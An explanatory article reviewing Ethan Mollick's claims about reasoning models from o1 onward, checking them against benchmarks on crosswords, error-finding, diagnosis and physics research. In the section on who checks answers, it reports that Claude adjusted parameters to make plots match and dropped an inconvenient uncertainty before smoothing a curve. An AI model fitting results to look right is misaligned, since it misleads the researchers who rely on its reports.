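# Ethan Mollick on Reasoning Models, from OpenAI's o1 Onward

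## What a reasoning model is, and Mollick's first test of one

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before giving a final answer. OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, after months of rumor about a project code-named Strawberry. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI for a general audience, reviewed it the same day. He has argued ever since that these models changed what AI can do. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI o1 Preview Breakthrough* (2026), in April 2026 he ranked o1-preview as the second most important release of the language-model era, after GPT-3.5, which started the chatbot boom.

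Mollick is an associate professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. His faculty profile, the Wharton School's *Ethan Mollick*, lists his subject as the effects of AI on work, entrepreneurship and education. He wrote the 2024 book *Co-Intelligence* and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, where he mostly reports what happened when he gave a model a real task. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) mentioned on launch day, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that Mollick had used o1-preview for a few weeks before its public release. Mollick tests models informally. In a passage Willison had quoted that July, he advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI fails at and to try them again on each new model. He says that no AI company pays or otherwise compensates him, and that OpenAI did not see his post before he published it. He does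 advise organizations, and the headline of a Wall Street Journal profile, listed by his university as *Meet the AI Expert Advising the White House, JPMorgan, Google*, includes one AI company. Both can be true, since advice can be unpaid, but early access is still valuable to a newsletter writer, and the companies decide who gets it.

### From one token at a time to thinking tokens

An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, express this as a product of probabilities, which in slightly simplified notation is:

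p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends only on the tokens before it, and the model never goes back to erase one. Jason Wei, a researcher who worked on o1, shows how awkward this is in his lecture slides by asking the audience to pretend to be ChatGPT and immediately start typing the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³ / 8. Hardly anyone can do this, but with paper it takes a minute to work out that 22 cubed is 10,648, an eighth of that is 1,331, and the square of 1,331 is 1,771,561.

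*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model answers before working through the problem. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 about prime numbers, the colleges of US senators, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and then justified that answer. For example, it said that 9,677, which is prime, was not prime, and offered 13 × 745 as proof, though that product is 9,685. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about such false claims in a new session, it rejected 87% of them, so ignorance can't explain most of these errors. A model trained to continue text coherently will tend to justify a wrong answer it has already written. GPT-4's accuracy on the questions was under 17%, but that figure is less informative because every question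 in a set had the same correct answer, so a simple bias toward the other answer would greatly lower the score.

The obvious remedy is to have the model write out its working before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by showing a model eight problems with step-by-step solutions before asking it a new one. Asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, a model prompted the usual way answered 27. After the worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On a standard set of math word problems, the scores of the largest models more than doubled. In two control experiments, the model wrote either a row of dots before its answer or its steps after the answer, and both times it did about as well as with no steps at all. The gain therefore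 depends on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

But the model also writes its chain of thought from left to right, so an early mistake there is as harmful as a wrong first word. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 4% of the games, and about 60% of its attempts could no longer succeed after the first step, which could be as short as "4 + 9". The researchers raised the success rate to 74% with a program that prompted the model for several possible next steps, had it rate them, and kept only the promising ones.

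OpenAI trained o1 to try and reject approaches within its own text. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch article, says that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to change approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* contrasts with the usual training by imitation. A model that learns by imitation gets credit for reproducing the next token of an example. If the example has "2+2=4", then "two and two make four" counts as just as wrong as "2+2=5". Reinforcement learning grades the response on whether it reached the right answer, and the wording matters much less. This training matters more as chains of reasoning get longer, because a model that has a 2% chance of error at each of 50 steps and can't recover from errors finishes correctly only about 36% of the time.

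OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek later did so for its own reasoning model, R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes DeepSeek's method, which gives an idea of what such training involves. DeepSeek rewarded an early version of R1 only for correct answers, which software could check, and for keeping to a format. The model began to re-examine its own steps and change strategy without being shown how. It is not publicly known how closely OpenAI's method resembled DeepSeek's.

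Thinking tokens are the tokens a reasoning model writes while working on a problem. Inference-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the power used to train it. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose as it used more inference-time compute, and a week later, in One Useful Thing's *Scaling*, Mollick called this a second scaling law. Willison noted that OpenAI suggested allowing around 25,000 thinking tokens for a suitable prompt and charged developers for them while keeping them hidden. OpenAI said it hid them partly so that it could monitor the unedited text for signs of manipulation, and it also mentioned competitive advantage. ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a model.

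### Eight clues from a crossword

Mollick's post "Something New: On OpenAI's 'Strawberry' and Reasoning" appeared in One Useful Thing in September 2024. Its main example is a crossword, which is a good test of a reasoning model because each answer constrains the others and a solver has to be willing to give up a guess. Mollick typed out eight clues from the upper left corner of a very hard puzzle, because o1-preview could not yet read images.

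For comparison, Mollick tried Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It wrongly put STAR at 1 down, tried to build the rest of the corner around it, and came nowhere near a solution. o1-preview worked for 108 seconds before answering. The clue for 1 down was "Galaxy cluster", and the setter meant the Samsung Galaxy, a phone, so the answer was APPS. Mollick missed this as well. o1-preview took the clue literally, went through the names of real galaxy clusters and settled on COMA. It then gave CONS for 1 across, OUCH for 12 across and MUSICIANS for 15 across, all incorrect.

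Those wrong answers begin with C, O and M, the first three letters of COMA. Willison picked out a line from the displayed reasoning in which the model flags that 1 across and 1 down start with different letters and proposes CONS as a possible replacement for LIES. So the model was revising its answers, which Claude had not done, but to fit COMA, its wrong answer for 1 down. Mollick then told it that 1 down was APPS. After another minute it had every answer right, and had also added a clue for 23 across that was not in the puzzle he gave it.

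This one puzzle shows that the model can drop a guess because it clashes with another, and can finish a hard corner once it has a single correct entry, but not how often this happens. Mollick reported one run per prompt, on a puzzle he had picked, and no run in which Claude got the same hint. Claude is also another company's model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of o1's training from the many other differences between the two. The "thoughts" he invited readers to inspect were the summary, not the thinking tokens themselves.

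A larger test, *CrossWordBench* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), came out the following spring. It gave more than 20 models newly generated crosswords, partly because published ones may already be in a model's training data. It measured how many words each model got right and how often its across and down answers agreed on the letter where they cross. On 100 English puzzles with 7×7 grids, the answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini agreed at 89% of crossings, and those from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main conventional model at the time of Mollick's post, agreed at 29%. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek's R1 and DeepSeek-V3, since DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. R1 got 65% of the words right and V3 got 30%, and their answers agreed at 68% and 19% of crossings. These results are consistent with Mollick's anecdote, but the best model still missed about a third of the words on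 these small grids, and one reasoning model trained mainly on math did worse than most of the conventional ones.

### Why he called it a paradigm change

Mollick also found weaknesses in o1-preview. He wrote that it was no better a writer than GPT-4o, and he kept using Claude to critique his posts because it had a better sense of style. o1-preview still made errors and hallucinated, and he thought it was limited by the "intelligence" of GPT-4o, which seemed to be its underlying model. OpenAI's own comparison fits his point about writing. Human raters, who did not know which model had written which response, preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in math, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. Understanding AI found another failure, which Mollick did not mention. In a chess position where GPT-4o correctly took an undefended queen with a pawn, o1-preview proposed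 an illegal move.

Mollick still called it a paradigm change, mainly because the model now worked out for itself how to approach a problem, which had been the job of the person writing the prompts. "Planning is a form of agency," he wrote. As an example, he pasted in a paper he had co-written and asked for a teaching simulator based on it. His only other instruction was to build the full code. The model produced complete results, and he felt his own part in the work shrinking.

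This is the more important claim, but it had thinner support. Mollick conceded that output as complex as the simulator is hard to evaluate, which is why he turned to a crossword. A crossword has a right answer, but it tests a kind of planning in which all the constraints are given. In September 2024, the view that the same ability would carry over to open-ended work was mostly a judgment based on a few weeks' use. The judgment was reasonable, and he was candid about its basis. Even Wei, who worked at OpenAI, found it hard to come up with prompts where GPT-4o fails, o1 succeeds and he could grade the answer, according to a quote published by Willison.

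### The PhD experts

Near the top of the post, Mollick wrote that o1-preview "can now beat human PhD experts in solving extremely hard physics problems." The remark matches a result on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's launch article. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, reports that skilled non-experts got only 34% right with web access and more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset is the hardest 198 questions, which both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

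OpenAI published the following percentages for a single attempt at each question. The last row is AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. OpenAI had released o1-preview to the public, but not yet o1.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Physics | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| Biology | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
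| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |

OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70% overall, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Over the whole test, o1-preview beat them by three or four percentage points, or about seven of the 198 questions. It scored 89.4% in physics, but OpenAI's article gives no physics score for the experts. Mollick's sentence therefore compares a physics result with a human average that includes chemistry and biology. o1-preview scored below that average in both of those subjects. OpenAI warned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

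A gain of 30 points in physics over GPT-4o is still very large. OpenAI later reported that o3, a successor to o1, scored 83.3% on the full Diamond set without tools, widening the narrow lead over the experts.

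## o1 and Deep Research: the claim that AI can now contribute to science and analysis

In December 2024, after OpenAI released the full o1 and a more powerful version called o1-pro, Mollick wrote in "What just happened", a post in One Useful Thing, that these models were "smart enough to make meaningful contributions to research". His examples were an error in a paper about kitchen utensils, a study of medical diagnosis, and a proof he had requested for a colleague. By April 2026 he had added a literature review, a statistical report and a complete research paper.

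A "meaningful contribution" is a low standard, since even a wrong proof can give a mathematician an idea. A researcher also needs to know how often the models help and how much work it takes to tell whether they have.

### Finding errors in papers

In 2024 an academic paper warned that black plastic utensils, some of them made from recycled electronic waste, could leach the flame retardant BDE-209 at close to the US Environmental Protection Agency's safe limit. Many people threw out their spatulas. Then Joe Schwarcz of McGill University noticed that a multiplication in the paper was off by a factor of 10, and that the exposure was far below the limit.

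Mollick read about this and pasted the paper's text into o1 from his phone, with the instruction "carefully check the math in this paper." o1 found the error immediately. Other models did not, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #95* that Claude found it with a little extra prompting. The error was already public, and although Mollick's prompt did not reveal it, the prompt did direct o1 to the math, where he knew there was an error. Someone checking an unfamiliar paper needs to know how often the model misses errors and how often it reports errors that aren't there. Mollick said he didn't know how often o1 could catch errors like this, and that it seemed important to find out.

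His test helped inspire The Black Spatula Project, an open effort to see how well language models find errors in scientific papers. Its founder, Steve Newman, had proposed checking 1,000 randomly chosen papers. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) reported that the project had analyzed around 500 so far. About 10% of the reported errors were false alarms, according to heise's *No more calculation errors?*, and Newman said the biggest bottleneck was finding experts to check the reports.

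*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors the models miss. Its benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted, 32 of which led to retractions. The researchers asked each model to list every error in a paper. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one (its precision).

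o3 did much better on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% of the errors when it had four attempts at each paper. It found none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1, a conventional model, found 44.4% of them. The black plastic error was a piece of arithmetic in plain text, so Mollick had probably tried o1 on the kind of error that suits reasoning models best. The evidence that reasoning itself helps is mixed. On 48 errors that a model could find without seeing the figures, DeepSeek's R1 had a recall of 14.8%, against 1.9% for a version of V3. But on the full set Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally badly with its reasoning mode on or off.

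SPOT's precision scores are probably too low, because Son and colleagues counted every reported error that was not on their list as false. After looking at some examples, they thought the models had seldom found genuine errors missing from the list. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Human reviewers examined all 316 errors that an AI checker had reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2% and an average of more than four genuine errors per paper. The reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 substantive. When the researchers planted 90 errors, the AI checker found 60% of them.

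Newer systems find more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of them, and Google's tool, which uses more inference-time compute, found 89.7%. The errors had been public for some time, so some of the corrections may have been in the model's training data. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, avoided that problem by planting 100 new errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms.

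So Mollick was right that the ability was real and worth measuring. In 2025, a single pass by o3 was a poor substitute for a reviewer. Now, in late 2026, reviewers can get very useful help from several systems used together. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents are finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases.

### The diagnosis study

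Mollick's second example was a working paper by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. He called it a bombshell and italicized "superhuman", but noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed and did not suggest that AI could replace doctors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, with "superhuman" removed from the title and abstract.

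Five of the experiments used written cases. In most of them, the researchers compared o1-preview with scores that doctors and GPT-4 had earned in earlier studies. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. Its largest lead was in deciding what to do next for a patient, where its median score on five cases was 89%, against 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using conventional resources.

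In other experiments, o1-preview had no clear lead. It was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss. On six further cases it scored 97%, GPT-4 scored 92% and doctors 74%, but with so few cases even the gap between o1-preview and the doctors fell just short of statistical significance. An earlier preprint reported the same results but claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". That claim overstated the results, and Mollick had emphasized the word in it that they supported least.

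The sixth experiment used the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. The full o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from an AI. This table gives the percentage of patients for whom a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

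| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Seen by an emergency physician | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

o1 had the largest lead at triage, when the least information was available. There it did better than Physician 1 on a net nine patients, and by admission the difference was two. This is good evidence about diagnosis from text, though it comes from two physicians at one hospital. Emergency doctors also see and hear the patient, and many of their decisions are about who needs treatment first and where to send them. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the press release was too optimistic in describing these as "emergency room decisions", because the task was to give a second opinion on a diagnosis.

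Mollick also wrote about second opinions, concluding that it might soon be a mistake not to use AI for one. The model's score does not show that a doctor who consults it will do better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the randomized trial that supplied the doctors' scores on the six cases above. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from the model. They may have prompted it badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression. A reasoning model might be more persuasive, but Brodeur and colleagues tested the models working alone, and they call for trials in actual care.

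### From a proof to a whole paper

The third example came from Daniel Rock, a colleague of Mollick's at Wharton. The universal approximation theorem holds, roughly, that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Rock wanted a proof that was not in the literature, for networks with more than two layers and finite width. Mollick gave the request to o1-pro but could not judge the result, and Rock and other experts could not tell at first glance whether it was right. The proof turned out to have errors, but some of its approaches were new to them and led to further thinking. "The model doesn't have to get proofs right to be useful," Rock told him. That claim is plausible, since colleagues are often useful in the same way, but it is hard to test because a failed proof counts in the model's favor as long as an expert finds it interesting.

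In February 2025, Mollick tested OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built on o3, on a question he could judge himself, which was when startups should stop exploring and begin to scale. He asked for a review of the academic research at the level of a graduate discussion, with a focus on high-quality papers and randomized trials. Deep Research asked him clarifying questions, then searched and read for about five minutes. It produced a 13-page, 3,778-word report with six citations and a few additional references. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that he would have been satisfied to see something like it from a beginning PhD student. The quotations were accurate, the links often led to the exact passage, and he saw no errors, though he couldn't guarantee there were none. Google's product of the same name, which then ran on a model without reasoning, cited far more sources, but their quality was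 mixed. He rated its report as very good undergraduate work.

His verdict is credible because he knows this literature, including the work of two colleagues that the report cited. But accurate citations do not show that a review is complete. Six citations are few for a contested question, which he half acknowledged by wishing for more, and the agent could not get past paywalls. A reader without his background could not tell if an important study was missing. The post also opens by crediting such systems with "the depth and nuance of human experts", which is much more than a beginning PhD student has.

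OpenAI had published graphs suggesting that Deep Research could handle 15% of research projects of high economic value and 9% of those of very high value. Mollick said the numbers deserved skepticism because OpenAI had not explained its method, but his own testing suggested they were "not entirely off base". His tests could show that the agent was useful, but hardly whether the right figure was 15% or, say, 5%.

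Mollick (2025) needed to give less direction in *On Jagged AGI*. He gave o3 a spreadsheet about historical machine learning systems and asked it to figure out what the data was, examine the implications statistically and produce a well-formatted PDF with graphs. He got a full analysis from that one prompt, then gave some feedback to improve the PDF. He was impressed by how much o3 did unaided, but he did not describe any check of the statistics.

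A year later he had a model carry out a whole research project. Mollick had studied crowdfunding in the early 2010s and had hundreds of data files he had never written up. For One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* (April 2026), he gave them to GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's app for coding and other computer work. He asked it to sort out the data, develop an interesting new hypothesis, test it in sophisticated ways and write an academic paper. He then had GPT-5.5 Pro comment on the paper and fed the comments back. He used four prompts in all and didn't edit the text himself.

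The literature review and the statistics were real, but Mollick criticized the research itself. He thought the hypothesis was "not that interesting", and the sophisticated methods had not removed standard concerns about causation. He would have been very happy with the paper as the outcome of a second-year PhD project. That is only a year above the level he gave Deep Research, but this task was much larger because the model also had to find a question in a collection of old files and test it.

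### Calculations and whole projects in physics

Mollick's examples are single runs that he graded himself. By late 2026, two large tests of research ability in physics had produced very different results. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighboring fields considerably longer. In one example, the solver has to find a paper about black holes in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically while correctly handling the points where the equations break down. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

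GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. It still got 46 without web search, which suggests it has memorized much of the literature. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in every such case. Each agent ran only once, and the researchers graded only final answers, but on calculations like these the best models now match or surpass leading specialists.

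*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole research projects. Its 56 tasks come from research by 42 physicists, and the original projects took about 270 days on average. The agent gets the kind of instructions a lab head might give at the start of a project. It then has 10 hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the task's author considers essential. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts (27.4%). GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%.

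The same model solves 98% of the problems in one test and less than a quarter in the other. Strict grading of the written paper accounts for only part of the gap, since Astra's numerical results were fully correct in just 39.3% of attempts. The physicists who reviewed its failures found few gaps in its knowledge of physics. They more often found a lack of rigor (48% of failures) or of an expert's intuition for what matters (34%). In a typical failure, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake. The physicists also found nine attempts that had failed unfairly, too few to change the overall result.

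AI has gone further in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in that field, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but that theoretical physics has had no comparable breakthrough. Their explanation is that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after choosing a question worth asking and turning it into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. They call this an impression, but it resembles Mollick's complaint about the crowdfunding hypothesis.

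### Who can check the answer

When Mollick posted the proof for Rock, he pointed out that you can't know whether such answers are right "unless you are a PhD in a field yourself". The experiences of two professors who later used AI in their own research show how demanding that condition is.

In late 2025, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation using only text prompts. The calculation concerned a number that describes the spray of particles from a collision between electrons and positrons, at a point where the standard approximations break down. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, one he was confident he could do himself. All the leading models failed when he asked for a paper on the problem in a single prompt. Claude produced a professional-looking draft in three days by working through a plan of 102 small tasks.

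When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In one graph, Claude had left out a source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. The formula the whole paper depended on was also wrong, because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without modifying it. Schwartz did not notice this right away and needed hours to confirm it, but Claude fixed it after a single prompt. After two weeks and 110 drafts, instead of the year he would normally have needed, Schwartz had a paper that he considers a valuable contribution to quantum field theory.

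The economist Joshua Gans used o1-pro to produce a paper in under an hour, and *Economics Letters* accepted it. He then spent 2025 writing papers with AI as fast as he could and sending them to journals without showing them to colleagues first. He checked the mathematics carefully but missed errors in the economics, such as mistakes about what each player in a model knows or whether an equilibrium was complete. Usually only one referee noticed them. At other times he spent days believing he had a result when he did not. He called the attempt to do research at high speed without much human input a failure, though he still found AI extremely useful.

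Mollick's rule that only an expert can judge the answer is true but a little optimistic, because experts can misjudge it too. Gans and Schwartz are both experts, and each missed plausible errors for a while. The experts behind *TheoPhysEval* at first rejected correct answers. Using other models as checkers helps, but not enough. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations and still found terms that all three had missed. Gans and Schwartz describe models from 2025, but the circular checks in *FrontierPhysics* show that much stronger models have the same weakness.

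Part of mathematics can now avoid this problem. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 with a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step. If Rock made his request today, he could ask for a formal proof and would only have to confirm that the formal statement was the theorem he meant. Economics and most of physics have no such way to check whether the equations describe the world correctly.

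A proof checker also can't show whether a result was worth having. Gans found that AI had removed the difficulties that used to make him stop and consider abandoning a project, so he finished papers on waiting at the airport and leaving a theater. He then learned from referees that the ideas were minor. He still starts his research with AI, but he now sets each paper aside for at least a month before sending it out.

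## DeepSeek R1, Gemini and o3: cheap reasoning, uneven ability and the human role

Access to o1-pro cost $200 a month when Mollick gave it his colleague's proof. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could use for free. Within a week, DeepSeek's app topped the iPhone download chart, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% in a day.

Mollick covered R1 that month in *Which AI to Use Now*, his guide to choosing an AI product, which he updated on February 15. Users could read R1's thinking, while OpenAI hid o1's. Mollick wrote that reasoning models "think in ways that feel eerily human" and gave R1's text as his example. He also liked that R1 was cheap to run and that anyone could download and modify it. He called it open source, but one reader objected that DeepSeek had released only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

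Mollick still considered OpenAI's o1 family the most capable. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek*, he wrote that R1 was "not generally a better model than o1 or Claude". He thought R1 surprised many people because they had only used free, weaker models. DeepSeek had reported performance comparable to o1's on reasoning tasks, but outside testers mostly agreed with Mollick. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* judged R1 very capable but less so than o1, and weaker at follow-up questions and long documents. The German research association LAION tested R1 on simple puzzles and found it about as good as o1-mini, the smallest model in the o1 family, but well short of o1-preview.

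The $5.5 million that alarmed investors was the price of the computing power for the main training run of V3, the model underneath R1. As Zvi pointed out, it left out the staff, the company's own chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Mollick's claim, which is better supported, was about the cost of running the model. But the blogger ndurner (2025) found that when an American company hosted R1, it cost as much as a well-prompted conventional model, or more.

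R1's readable thinking probably contributed more to its appeal than its test scores did. In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, Zvi argued that it made people trust the model, and he quoted a user who valued it for showing early on that the model had misunderstood a request. It can also reveal stranger failures, as on ndurner's hardest task, where R1 seemed to reach the right result in its thinking but left it out of the answer. A user who saw only the answer would have concluded that R1 could not do the task.

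Mollick disagreed with the many people who took R1 as evidence that AI progress had been oversold. He thought it "signals the opposite", because it proved that large improvements were still possible. He was also almost certain that competition would now speed up development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that week to bring some releases forward. But Zvi already expected o3-mini within a week or two, so it is hard to tell how much of what followed was due to DeepSeek.

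### Reasoning that a small model can't use

The full R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer. Zvi reported in *On DeepSeek's r1* that DeepSeek therefore also released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They were versions of Qwen and Llama, two existing families of open models. When demand overwhelmed the companies hosting R1, people turned to the smaller models. Mollick, as quoted by ndurner, said "it's kind of depressing" and complained that a small model writes out its reasoning but "is not smart enough to actually use it".

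The way DeepSeek made these models suggests an explanation. It collected about 800,000 samples of good output and trained the small models to imitate them, a method called distillation. This teaches a small model to write "wait, let me check that" where R1 wrote it, but the check only helps if the model can tell a right step from a wrong one. R1 often can, because it is much larger and has learned far more. A small model may raise a doubt, consider an alternative and confirm its conclusion, yet still be wrong because it lacks a fact it needed.

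In mathematics, however, the small models did use their reasoning. AINews' *DeepSeek R1* reported that the smallest of the six scored 28.9% on the high-school competition AIME and beat both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on math tests. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions outperformed o1-mini in math and coding, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). DeepSeek also found that training a small model to imitate R1 helped it more than applying reinforcement learning to it directly. Imitation may work so well on competition problems because they require long chains of small steps and relatively few facts. Mollick's complaint is plausible for the smallest models on general questions, but too harsh as a verdict on all six.

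### Google catches up, then falls off the list

Google had released a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, its smaller and faster model, in December 2024. Understanding AI described it as not quite as good as o1. Mollick called the Google model excellent, but he was less impressed by Google's research agent. He compared OpenAI's Deep Research to a PhD analyst who reads relatively few sources and writes a sophisticated report, and Google's agent to a summary of the open web. In February 2025 he expected Google to close that gap soon.

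Two months later Mollick asked Google's agent for a history of the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in "On Jagged AGI" he called the 26-page result "really solid". In the same post he called Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's new reasoning model, "as 'smart' as o3", though without o3's full ability to act as an agent. The expectation seems to have come true quickly for research reports, but the evidence is thin because he did not give OpenAI's agent the same assignment.

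In November 2025, Mollick gave Google's next model, Gemini 3, a much harder test, which he described in *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* (Mollick, 2025). He gave it access to a directory of decade-old crowdfunding research, containing files with names like "project_final_seriously_this_time_done.xls". It recovered corrupted data and prepared the rest for analysis. He then asked for an original paper on an important theoretical topic in entrepreneurship or strategy, without suggesting a hypothesis. After a couple of vague requests for improvement, Gemini had produced a 14-page paper. It had also devised its own measure of how unusual each crowdfunding idea was, based on comparing the idea's description with the others.

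Mollick thought the idea was good and compared the work to that of a competent graduate student, though some of the statistics needed improvement and some of the theorizing went further than the evidence allowed. When he repeated the test with GPT-5.5 the following April, he again compared the result to a graduate student's work, this time a second-year PhD student's, but found the hypothesis dull. The instructions differed, so GPT-5.5 wasn't necessarily worse at choosing a question. The two models were released five months apart and got nearly the same grade, but his scale is too coarse to show whether the research had improved.

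Gemini was among the leading models in Mollick's February 2026 guide, alongside GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to the blogger untest3d's summary, *Ethan Mollick's guide to AI in the agentic era* (2026). It was gone from the guide by July. Willison (2026) explained that the guide was now mostly about agents that can do many hours of human work in one go, and that Google had no established product to compete with OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work or Anthropic's Cowork. Google had, however, launched Antigravity with Gemini 3, a coding agent that Mollick had praised as useful to people who don't program.

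Google therefore matched the product Mollick was writing about in February 2025, but by the summer of 2026 he no longer thought that product mattered most. Google lost its place because of much the same weakness he had seen in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was limited as an agent.

### A cheese shop and a surgeon

"On Jagged AGI" was Mollick's response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had declared that o3 was AGI. AGI refers to AI that can do human-level tasks in general, but people don't agree on how many tasks that includes, or on whether "human-level" means an average person or an expert. Mollick presented reasons to believe Cowen, then reasons to doubt him.

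For his first example, Mollick expanded a request he had given GPT-4 for his book *Co-Intelligence*, which was to write marketing slogans for a new cheese shop. He asked o3 to write 20 slogans, develop criteria and pick the best, build a financial and marketing plan that took account of the competition, generate a logo, and mock up a website with suitable cheeses. o3 did all of this from one prompt in under two minutes, searching the web and writing code as it worked. Mollick stressed that his instructions were vague and that o3 had needed common sense to fill them in. He did not assess the quality of the financial plan, so the example is better evidence of o3's range than of its business judgment.

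Mollick's second example was an altered version of a classic riddle. In the original, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son," and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the version Mollick used, a boy arrives after an accident and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!" This version has no puzzle to solve, but o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick explained that the original appeared so often in o3's training data that the model did not account for the changes.

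Several readers of One Useful Thing objected that o3 had only corrected what looked like a typo, and some admitted to making the same mistake. One reported that o3 got the answer right on a second try. The typo defense is reasonable, since people usually want a model to correct for their typos, but changing "can" back to "can't" does not restore the riddle, because the dead father and the line about the surgeon's son are still missing. A reader has to supply most of the story from memory to arrive at "the mother". People who know the riddle do that too, which makes the error less alien than Mollick implied, but it is still an error. As another reader suggested, the best response would have been to ask Mollick what he meant.

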